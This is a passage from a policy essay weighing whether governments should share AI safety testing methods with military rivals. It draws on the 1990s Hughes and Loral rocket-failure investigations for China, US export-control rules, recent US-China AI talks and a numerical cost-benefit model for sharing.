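The PAL remains a fair precedent for AI measures that only restrain a weapon, such as Matheny's lock or a rule that sends a drone home when it loses its radio link. The fog test is more like redesigning warheads to make them safer. Hecker cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that Chinese scientists used their last series of nuclear tests, between 1992 and 1996, to develop warheads that were lighter and smaller as well as safer. The test during Hecker's visit demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several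 on one missile. American help with such a redesign might have made an accident less likely, but the United States could not have ensured that China used the help only for safety.

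## The Long March rocket investigations of 1995 and 1996

In the 1990s the American satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped Chinese engineers find out why their rockets kept failing. The companies wanted cheap launches that didn't destroy their satellites, and were not trying to prevent a war. Several US agencies later concluded that the help could also make Chinese missiles more reliable. The fullest account is the Cox Committee's 1999 report, which also humiliated China's nuclear weapons scientists.

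### Apstar-2 and the nose cone

On 26 January 1995 a Long March 2E rocket exploded about 50 seconds after lift-off, destroying Apstar-2, a satellite built by Hughes. Hughes had lost another satellite, Optus B2, 48 seconds into a Long March 2E flight in December 1992. According to the committee's chapter on the two losses, *Optus B2, Apstar 2 Launch Failures* (GovInfo), Hughes engineers both times blamed the fairing, the nose cone that protects a satellite on its way through the atmosphere.

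After the first loss, Hughes had recommended reinforcing the fairing. The Chinese designers added rivets and screws but didn't change the structure, because that would have meant admitting fault. One Hughes engineer called their proposals "token changes". The rocket's next launch for Hughes, in August 1994, succeeded, but Apstar-2 was then lost.

Hughes concluded that strong winds had opened the fairing's seam and cracked its dome. The collapsing fairing crushed the satellite's fuel tanks, and the resulting fire destroyed the rocket. Chinese engineers blamed the connection between the satellite and the rocket, where they thought vibration had damaged the satellite. They also feared that nobody would insure future launches if the fairing was blamed. In July 1995 the two sides issued a joint statement that gave both explanations. China nevertheless strengthened the fairing, improved its calculations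 and set stricter wind limits for launches.

Hughes gave China some of its findings in writing. Sharing information that could improve a Chinese rocket required a licence from the State Department, but Hughes took its charts, and later its final reports, to the Commerce Department. An official there cleared them because he assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite. He later admitted that this was a mistake.

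Hughes also sent engineers to Beijing to work with their Chinese counterparts on coupled loads analysis, which combines mathematical models of the rocket and the satellite to calculate the forces on each during flight. Hughes had found the Chinese analysis deficient, and the Defense Department thought it reasonable to infer that the Americans had passed on enough know-how to correct it. According to a Chinese rebuttal of July 1999, posted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1999), engineers all over the world use the method and have described it in open publications. Both claims may be true. Alexander Flax, the committee's technical consultant, said that applying such well-established methods successfully is as much an art learned from experience as a science.

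### Intelsat 708 and the guidance system

On 15 February 1996 the first Long March 3B tipped over before it cleared the launch tower. It hit a hillside after 22 seconds, destroying a nearby village and Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but others have estimated about 100.

Within two weeks, Chinese investigators had traced the failure to the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that measures the rocket's orientation. They thought a wire to a motor on the unit's inner frame had broken. The rocket had veered three times, about seven seconds apart, so they proposed that the wire had repeatedly come loose and reconnected.

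Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures and demanded an independent review. China's state launch company asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to lead it. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired experts from elsewhere. They met the Chinese investigators in California and then in Beijing. The committee's chapter on the crash, also published by GovInfo, describes their objections:

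- The Chinese simulation reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight.
- A wire that broke once and stayed broken would be a simpler explanation, and the break could be somewhere else.
- A sensor on another part of the unit, the follow-up frame, had sent a flat signal throughout the flight when it should have oscillated. The Chinese engineers had dismissed this as bad data.

The reviewers recommended tests that would confirm or rule out each possible cause. Loral's Nick Yen faxed a draft of their report to China on 7 May and the final version on 10 May. Nobody in the US government had reviewed it, and Loral had no licence for the work. A Defense Department analyst found out from an article in a trade newspaper.

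Around 20 May, the Chinese engineers switched from testing the inner frame to testing the follow-up frame. Within about a month they found the fault there, and they eventually traced it to faulty joints in a power amplifier.

A team from several US agencies later credited the reviewers with suggesting causes that China had apparently not considered. But the Chinese company had listed a break in the follow-up frame's circuit as a possible cause in March 1996, then ruled it out in April. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by making the Chinese engineers reconsider a cause they had ruled out too early.

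In April 1997 China announced 44 corrective actions, which together covered all the reviewers' recommendations. Only two clearly matched the list China had presented before the review. Loral maintained that none of the improvements resulted from its participation. The timing makes that hard to believe, but it doesn't show how long the Chinese engineers would have taken on their own. They already had the flat signal, and they might eventually have asked why their simulation stopped matching the flight after eight seconds.

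The advice also had a safety purpose. Loral's president said he let Lim lead the review because of serious safety problems at the launch site, and the report urged China to deal with them. A more reliable guidance system makes a rocket less likely to hit a village, but it also makes a missile's warhead more likely to reach its target.

### Did any missile benefit?

Launch rockets and long-range ballistic missiles share many technologies, and in China the same organisations worked on both. One of the Chinese engineers at the review meetings was vice-director of an institute that designed guidance equipment. The Cox Committee thought he had probably made sure that missile designers used anything valuable he learned.

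US agencies agreed that a better fairing could make a missile more reliable but would not increase its range or accuracy. Reliability still matters on its own. If 20 missiles each have an 80% chance of working, 16 will work on average. If the chance rises to 90%, the average rises to 18, so the attacker gains two working missiles without building any.

The agencies disagreed about how much the advice had helped. The committee's report includes these assessments:

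| Agency and date | Failure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, June 1996 | Intelsat 708 | The review report disclosed no significant missile technology or know-how. |
| Defense Department, August 1996 | Intelsat 708 | The reviewers very likely led China to the true cause. Their advice could do moderate harm to US security. |
| State Department, March 1997 | Intelsat 708 | The information could significantly improve the reliability of the Long March 3B's guidance system. |
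| Defense Technology Security Administration, May 1997 | Intelsat 708 | The help was likely to make both rockets and ballistic missiles more reliable. |
| Interagency team, July 1998 | Intelsat 708 | China may have found the cause sooner, and its missiles could become more reliable. |
| Defense Department, December 1998 | Apstar-2 | Any benefit to missiles would be largely limited to a more reliable fairing. |
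| State Department, December 1998 | Apstar-2 | The investigation served as a "tutorial" with lessons for missiles, but the damage was hard to quantify. |

The CIA's conclusion was the most reassuring, but the agency had examined only the reviewers' report, and only for how it might help ballistic missiles. The Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews exports, was the most alarmed, though it only predicted an effect on missiles. None of these assessments identifies a missile that worked because of the advice.

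The parts themselves may have been of little use in missiles. China's missiles in service had no fairings, although future ones with several warheads probably would. The Cox Committee believed that a more rugged version of the Long March 3B's guidance system could work in the DF-31, a missile China planned to move by road, but the interagency team thought China was unlikely to use the system in future intercontinental missiles.

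That team was more concerned that China had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure. An engineer who has learned to test every explanation against all the flight data can do the same when a missile fails. A rival could reuse the fog test in the same way.

### What the launch record can show

By October 2003, China had reported 28 successful launches in a row since the failures of 1992, 1995 and 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on possible missile technology transfers. If one launch in ten still failed, the chance of 28 straight successes would be only about 5% (0.9<sup>28</sup> ≈ 0.05), so Chinese rockets had probably become quite reliable.

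But the record can't show how much of the improvement came from American advice. China was also gaining experience and making its own changes, under pressure from insurers. The count includes government and military launches as well as commercial ones, and it doesn't separate rockets with the repaired parts from rockets that never had those parts.

There is even less evidence about the Long March 2E, the rocket that carried Apstar-2. It failed on two of its first five flights. After the changes to its fairing, it flew successfully in November and December 1995, and China had not used it again by the time of the Cox report. Even if its chance of failure had stayed at 40%, it would have had a 36% chance of succeeding both times. Hughes also pointed out that the three earlier successes took place in calmer winds, so the weather could explain part of the record.

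### The settlements

In 1996 Loral told the State Department that its employees had acted in good faith and that harm to American interests appeared minimal. Hughes said its employees' part in the review had involved no unauthorized export.

In January 2002, Loral settled with the U.S. Department of State for $20 million without admitting or denying the charges. It agreed to pay $14 million in cash and spend $6 million on complying with export rules. Loral announced that the Justice Department had closed its investigation of the company (SpaceNews, *Justice Department Declines Further Action*).

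Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, settled in March 2003 for $32 million. Of that, $20 million was cash and $12 million was for compliance measures, some already carried out. SpaceNews reported that the agreement resolved 123 charges, including some about other dealings with China. In a joint statement published by Boeing (2003), the two companies admitted, contrary to Hughes's earlier public comments, that Hughes should have obtained licences. They also acknowledged that such help could aid missile development.

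The settlements don't prove that any missile improved. The government accused the companies of helping China without permission, which could be an offence even if the advice was useless.

### Satellites as munitions

Congress responded by moving control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, which licenses weapons. The change took effect on 15 March 1999. A US agreement that had allowed China to launch American satellites expired at the end of 2001, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing (2003).

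The new rules also applied to sales to friendly countries. An American company might need a munitions licence to sell a satellite to a European customer, or even to discuss the satellite's design in detail. European manufacturers began to offer satellites without controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets could launch these satellites. American companies blamed the rules for lost sales, but demand for commercial satellites also fell in the early 2000s, so it is hard to say how many of those losses the rules caused.

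A law signed in January 2013 let the government relax the controls, which it did in 2014 by returning most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list. The ban on sending them to China remained. Congress had adopted the controls because of advice given to China, but they also restricted trade with allies, and Congress took 14 years to undo that restriction.

### What the rules mean for military AI

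American law requires a licence for a "defense service", which means helping a foreigner with an item on the US munitions list. The 1992 definition that applied to Hughes covered activities including design, engineering, repair and modification, and the current definition also lists testing. An armed drone is a munition, so an American engineer who helped a Chinese company test one in fog would almost certainly need a licence. There is no exception for work meant to prevent accidents, and American policy is to refuse such licences for China.

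Using only public information doesn't create one either, as Loral accepted in its settlement. The Cox Committee gives an example of how the State Department applies this rule. Anyone may hand a foreigner an encyclopedia article. But an experienced engineer who hands over the same article during a technical discussion may be providing a defense service, because the choice of article can guide the foreigner towards a solution.

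The same principle would cover much of the advice one AI engineer might give another. Before the 1996 review, a Loral export official told the reviewers that they didn't need a licence to ask questions or to accept or reject the Chinese conclusions. But asking about the flat signal was enough to point the Chinese engineers towards the fault. An American who asks a drone's designers whether they have tested it at dusk could help them just as much.

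The export rules, however, generally exempt information that anyone can obtain, as well as basic and applied research that scientists at American universities intend to publish. American scientists can therefore publish a general method for testing image classifiers in fog, and Chinese drone engineers can read it.

The rules are less clear for work between these two cases. For example, American and Chinese scientists might study how driverless cars see in fog while one of the Chinese scientists also advises an army laboratory. The joint paper would probably be exempt, but the Americans' private advice about why a particular classifier failed might not be. Unpublished civilian test software usually falls under the Commerce Department's separate rules, which depend on what the software does, who receives it and whether the use is military.

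A discussion can also move from published research to a particular weapon in a few minutes. The US government had no monitors at the 1996 review meetings. If it licensed similar talks about military AI, its monitors would need to understand the subject well enough to notice when general discussion had turned into advice about a particular drone.

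## Would a rival accept the help and return it?

Export licences matter only if a rival wants the advice. China's launch company asked for outside reviewers in 1996 because its insurers demanded them. Armies don't insure their drones, so a government can refuse safety help without losing customers. It can also accept the help and use only part of it.

Suppose a sharer gives a rival the fog test and expects it to prevent ten accidents a year, six because commanders ground the drone in thick fog and four because engineers retrain the classifier. If the engineers use the test but the commanders ignore its results, it prevents only four accidents, and the rival still gets the better weapon.

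The sharer can defend the exchange more easily at home if the recipient gives something back, such as reports of its own accidents. Governments have been discussing military AI since 2023, and those discussions provide some evidence of what they accept and give in return, though mostly about offers much smaller than a fog test.

### Declarations on military AI

The first international summit on responsible military AI took place in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action". The hosts had not invited Russia. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the text, and the United States and China were not among them.

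The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 countries have joined, but China and Russia have not. Members agree to test military AI rigorously throughout its life and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each member does this on its own and doesn't have to show the others how.

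China endorsed the vaguest of these texts and declined the more detailed ones. The United States refused in 2026 after a change of president, so who signs depends on more than the wording.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards, the Americans said that the two sides had exchanged views on managing AI's risks and that the American side had raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Knight and Singer, in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, blame the failure of the talks on a mismatch between the technical experts Washington sent and the diplomats Beijing sent, who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls.

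That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither country had to show the other how its launch orders work.

In September 2026 the two governments tried again, this time as part of their trade talks, a link The Korea Times' commentator had advised both to avoid. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline for AI incidents. Bessent hoped to discuss protocols for AI agents that escape control and for misuse by non-state groups, as the Hong Kong site now財經 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

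Trump and Xi approved the incident channel at the White House a few days later. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). It also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but Chinese officials have continued to say "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the purpose was to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)).

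On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No other official contact has come as close to sharing assurance techniques.

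Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, before that month's deadline. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or start date (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Neither side's account describes a separate session of experts or an exchange of test practices.

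Bessent gave the most specific result in a television interview on 20 November. He said both presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation" should start without a human, which is a different promise, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of whether a human could approve a whole operation once or a commander would have to confirm every strike. If one approval is enough, an officer could send 20 drones into a valley and let their classifiers choose which trucks to strike.

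The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, Centrum.cz noted. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

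### What the parties have to tell each other

| Contact or text | United States | China | Russia | Information the parties must share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited | Nothing binding |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not join | Did not join | A public statement of commitment |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Took part | Took part | No part | Nothing beyond the views exchanged there |
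| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Nothing binding |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | No part | Nothing |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Nothing binding |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | No part | Alerts about serious AI incidents |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | No part | Nothing published; Washington expects to exchange testing practices |
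| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Announced it | Confirmed only human control of AI in general | No part | Nothing published |

None of these contacts is known to have transferred a test method or an assurance technique. The exchange Bessent expects would be the first, and it concerns advanced models before their release rather than weapons.

The incident channel is the only arrangement that commits both sides to share facts about failures. Its usefulness depends on what counts as a serious incident and how soon a government must report it. For rules on AI companies, GCSP's commentary suggests a definition that includes stolen models, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and significant loss of control. It also suggests a deadline of about 72 hours. That might be soon enough for a stolen model, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. A stray drone would need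 a direct military phone line, which would help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

It is also hard to tell whether a partner is giving help in return. If the United States reports five incidents in a year and China reports none, American officials can't tell whether Chinese systems had no incidents or Beijing didn't report them. A test method is easier to judge, because engineers can run it and see whether it finds faults.

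### Contact with Russia

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first meeting of all three leaders. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. Wang said the three countries would stay in contact at the working level, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

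Croucher's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, does not list AI among the leaders' commitments. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that they also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but gives no details. Even if they made that pledge, Washington and Moscow have announced no AI channel like the one with Beijing. If Poseidon strayed into American waters, Russia would have to use older arrangements, such as the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which requires each side to tell the other at once about an accident that could cause a nuclear explosion.

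Russia has a closer connection with China. According to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, Russia belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members and which has since grown to 37. Membership gives Russia somewhere other than Washington to discuss AI, but it is no evidence that the Russian and Chinese armies share test methods.

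### Why a recipient might refuse

A rival may suspect the motive behind an offer. In May 2026 Bessent said he didn't think there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead. He added that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the talks are partly meant to preserve the American lead. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, said after the Shenzhen summit that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

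American policy gives this suspicion some support. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The restrictions may be justified, but they make it harder to present safety help as a favour. If the help includes software, the recipient also has to worry about a backdoor, as Pakistan did with American nuclear locks.

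Accepting help can also expose a weakness. To adapt the fog simulation to another country's drone, the sharer's engineers would need to know which camera it carries, how high it flies and at what visibility it starts to fail, all of which would help an enemy. The recipient could avoid this by taking the general method and running it privately. But then the sharer would get no test results in return and would not find out whether commanders had grounded the drone or engineers had merely improved it.

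The recipient may not want the restraint that comes with the help either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He also warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Requiring an officer to check every target could help prevent that, but it would take away some of the speed, so an army that most needs such a rule may be especially unwilling to adopt it.

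Some governments prefer to do the work themselves. The United States allows China to buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but Bessent said that China had ordered few because it was building its own chips. That is an American official's explanation, and Chinese buyers may have other reasons. Still, a country that passes up foreign chips it needs for AI seems unlikely to depend on a rival to tell it whether its weapons work.

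China also has its own growing system for testing civilian AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have a framework that requires developers to test for extreme risks before release, and GCSP sees Chinese technical standards moving in the same direction. These institutions make American help less necessary, but they also make an exchange between equals more realistic, because Chinese specialists now have methods and findings to offer.

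### Evidence that China might take part

Chinese leaders say they want to cooperate. In October 2026 Wang told two American visitors that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, and two weeks later the Chinese summary of a video call between He Lifeng and Bessent recorded serious concern over American trade restrictions but did not mention AI (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative*, 2026).

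Wang was also asking for jointly written rules rather than help, whereas Bessent spoke in May of spreading American rules. A test standard drafted by both countries might therefore win Chinese support even if China would refuse the same standard from the United States alone. But the United States would have to let Chinese officials change the draft, and some of their changes might favour Chinese weapons.

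Knight and Singer describe a case in which China adopted safety rules after foreign criticism. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, revealed that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies to try to protect them from HIV. The Chinese government first praised the work and then punished him. International bodies encouraged China to develop ethical standards, and American senators introduced a resolution in favour of cooperation. China outlawed unauthorized editing of genes that children can inherit, required central approval for human gene-editing research and set up a national ethics committee. At least on paper, many of its rules now match those in Europe and North America.

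China had good reasons of its own to act in the gene-editing case, since the scandal was public and had embarrassed the government. The new rules also did not restrict its army. The government could keep a military drone accident secret, and its generals might oppose any rule that limited how they used the weapon. The case therefore gives more reason to hope for civilian AI standards than for military ones.

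Unofficial talks have produced more text than official ones. A dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University led to a joint glossary of AI terms. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The *Singapore Consensus* sets out shared research priorities. None of these texts contains a test that an army could run on a drone, and the scientists who signed them cannot bind their governments.

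Knight and Singer would bring the two levels closer by inviting experts who work outside government but have access to it, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They also suggest that a third country, such as Britain, could keep the conversation going when US-China relations worsen.

Such a group could develop concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start or prolong a war, which Liao points out are lacking. Suppose American and Chinese experts studied a fictional drone that strays towards a warship in fog. Each side could explain what its officers would probably assume, whom they would call and how long they would wait before firing. Neither would have to reveal a real drone's faults or hand over a test method. Each would get something in return, a better idea of how the other might react.

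## How to weigh a specific proposal

A government can weigh a particular offer by comparing the accidents it would prevent with the weapons it would speed up, as long as it measures both in the same unit, such as lives or money. All the numbers in the calculation below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

### Building the calculation

In the earlier break-even example, a rival's 100 drones cause 0.4 accidents a month. The sharer's method cuts each drone's accident rate by three quarters. The rival then fields 200 more drones, and total accidents fall to 0.3 a month.

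Each accident costs the sharer 100 units on average. Many accidents hurt only the rival's own army and cost the sharer nothing, but a few are very serious. For example, direct damage might average 20 units, and one accident in 1,000 might start a war that costs the sharer 80,000:

20 + 80,000/1,000 = 100.

Preventing 0.1 accidents a month therefore saves the sharer 10 units a month.

The sharer also has to count the 200 extra drones. If each one costs it c units a month, sharing breaks even when

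0.1 × 100 = 200 × c, or c = 0.05.

A drone would do the sharer that much expected harm if the chance of war in any month were one in 1,000 and each drone did 50 units of damage in that war.

The original 100 drones also become more effective. If each does the sharer 0.02 units more harm a month than before, that adds 2 units a month, and sharing now breaks even only if each new drone does 0.04 units of harm a month.

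The remaining estimates are q, the chance that the rival adopts the method; T, the number of months until the rival would have it anyway; and L, any one-off loss from information that leaks during the exchange. Altogether,

value of sharing = q × T × (a × h − n × c − m × d) − L,

where a is the number of accidents prevented each month, h the harm per accident, n the number of extra systems, c the monthly cost of each, m the number of existing systems and d the added monthly cost of each.

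If nothing leaks, the chance of adoption doesn't affect whether an offer is worth making. It multiplies the gains and losses equally, so an offer worth making at 90% is still worth making at 10%. If the rival uses only part of the help, retraining its classifier but ignoring the warnings about fog, that lowers a, not q.

A leak changes this, because it harms the sharer whether or not the rival adopts anything. Suppose the sharer loses 0.03 units a month to each new drone and no more than before to the existing drones. Sharing then gains it 4 units a month if the rival adopts, or 96 over 24 months. If the talks reveal a weakness in the sharer's own drones and it loses 30 units as a result, the offer is worthwhile only if the chance of adoption is above about 31%. Some leaks may help, though. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals who learn they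 are far apart in capability compete less.

Sharing a method does less good and less harm if the rival would soon discover it independently. If the rival would have the method in six months instead of 24, the gain of 96 units falls to 24, which is no longer enough to offset the 30-unit loss from the leak. If each new drone had instead done 0.07 units of harm, sharing would have lost 96 units over 24 months, and that loss would also fall to 24. "They will find it anyway" is therefore a reason to worry less about the decision, but it doesn't show that sharing is harmless.

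This holds even if the rival builds slowly. At ten drones a month, its factory needs 20 months to build 200, and sharing starts that build-up six months sooner. In total, that adds 1,200 months of drone service and prevents 0.6 accidents, the same as if all 200 drones had appeared at once. But the drop in accidents comes first and most of the drones come later, so an official who looks only at the first year will overrate the offer. New drones may also fail more often than old ones. Geist and Lohn, whom Stafford and colleagues quote, expect the riskiest period to come immediately after AI makes something new possible.

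### How existing frameworks compare

Governments already make similar decisions about software flaws. When an American agency discovers a flaw, it can tell the manufacturer, who will probably fix it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* sets out how agencies choose. They weigh defence, intelligence and police operations, business, and relations with other countries, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. IPCO's *The Equities Process* describes a similar procedure at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

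If a rival's drone can't see through fog, the country offering help could either help fix the flaw or exploit it, as with a flaw in software. But Americans often use the flawed software themselves, so a fix protects them directly. The helping country's army doesn't fly the rival's drones, so it gains only from there being fewer accidents.

When sharing classified military information with foreign governments or international organizations, American officials must show a clearly defined benefit to the United States, release no more than the purpose requires, and consider whether the recipient can and will protect it. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) governs such releases within the Pentagon. Aftergood (2017) notes in *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* that officials sometimes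 grant exceptions, even for countries that are not allies. Universities also check whether a foreign partner has military links or appears on a sanctions list. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that few such checks consider the particular technology, which is why they proposed their four risks.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) has the framework closest to this calculation. It examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, partly by considering whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It concludes that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves.

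The same is true of armies. Multiplying q by T gives the expected number of months for which sharing makes a difference. A weak army that has a 10% chance of making the fog test work and would need 60 months to develop it alone gets 6 months. A leading army that has a 90% chance and would need only 4 months gets 3.6. An army in between that has a 60% chance and would need 24 months gets 14.4, so both the benefits and the dangers of sharing are greatest for the army in between.

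Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that a result can be published because another researcher will soon publish it anyway. They ask instead what decision we would want the whole field to make. By that reasoning, T should include the rival's own work but not what the sharer's allies are expected to give the rival. Otherwise several allies could each share the fog test because each assumed another was about to. Their framework deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out military instability, so it doesn't count harms like the 200 extra drones.

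*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a quicker method for government AI safety institutes that share information with an international network. The institute checks whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. Information that raises neither concern is a "No Brainer" to share, unclear cases form a "Gray Area", and the rest is "High Trust" information that the institute should not share with the network by default. An official can apply this method in an afternoon, but the network is not a group of military rivals, and the method doesn't account for how many weapons the recipient might field.

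### Four proposals

The table is based on the assumption that the sharer loses 0.05 units a month for each extra drone. Without an exchange, there are 0.4 accidents a month, each causing a loss of 100 units.

| Proposal | Accidents a month | Harm to the sharer per accident | Extra drones | Monthly balance if the rival adopts it | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | 0.4 | 80 | 0 | +8 | Harm per accident |
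| Common test terminology | 0.399 | 100 | 0 | +0.1 | Change in accidents |
| Fail-safe rule for lost contact | 0.3 | 100 | 10 | +6.5, after 3 units of cost to the sharer's own forces | Chance of adoption |
| Robust target recognition | 0.3 | 100 | 200 | −2, after 2 units for more effective existing drones | Extra drones and their cost |

**An incident hotline** leaves the drones as faulty as before, but it gives the rival almost no reason to build more of them. It helps only if a call changes what the other side does, so its value depends on how much it reduces the harm from each accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help but says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not deliberate. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article,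 asks who will staff each end.

The person at each end of the line also has to learn of an incident before reporting it. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate commentary, that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September doesn't require it either. China has stricter rules, but several agencies share enforcement. An army should know about its own stray drone, so the problem is greater for civilian AI agents. Regular contact could also help officials recognise a credible message. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, want the two governments to be used to talking before they need the line.

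Leaks are a smaller concern if reports are brief. Thurnherr puts definitions of AI incidents in the "No Brainers" group but puts detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies in the "High Trust" group, because those reports could reveal how to break in. A navy could report that it has lost control of a drone, and where, without explaining why.

**Common test terminology** has little effect on accidents by itself. At the table's assumed rate of one accident prevented in 400, it saves the sharer a tenth of a unit a month. Its main value is in supporting other cooperation. If an agreed definition of "loss of control" made hotline messages clearer and cut the harm per accident from 80 units to 75, it would save another 2 units a month, 20 times the direct gain. RAND also argues that contact between experts now may make deeper cooperation possible later, even if both sides only restate points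 of agreement at early meetings.

A shared vocabulary can make research too uniform. Thurnherr warns of a "monoculture" in which institutes stop checking each other's methods. If both navies used the same list of test conditions and it left out dusk, both could field drones that fail at dusk.

**A fail-safe rule for drones that lose contact** would tell them to hold fire and fly home. The rule is so simple that the rival's engineers have surely thought of it. If their drones don't follow it, the rival's army has probably decided against it, so explaining it would achieve nothing. A mutual promise to follow the rule might help, but it would bind the sharer too. An enemy could then send the sharer's drones home by jamming their radios, a loss listed in the table as 3 units a month.

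The sharer bears this loss even if the rival secretly breaks the promise. If the rival keeps it, the sharer gains 9.5 units a month before subtracting the loss. So even though nothing leaks, the promise is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival keeps it is above about one in three.

**Robust target recognition** is the fog test plus the retraining that follows. It prevents as many accidents as the fail-safe rule, but it leads the rival to field 200 extra drones instead of ten, and it makes the rival's existing drones more dangerous in a war. With these numbers, the sharer loses 2 units a month.

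The answer would change if the rival could not build more drones, for example because it was short of chips. Accidents among the existing 100 would then fall from 0.4 to 0.1 a month, reducing the sharer's losses by 30 units, while the drones' greater effectiveness would still add only 2. Before offering help with target recognition, a government therefore needs to know what limits the rival's production.

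### What the calculation handles badly

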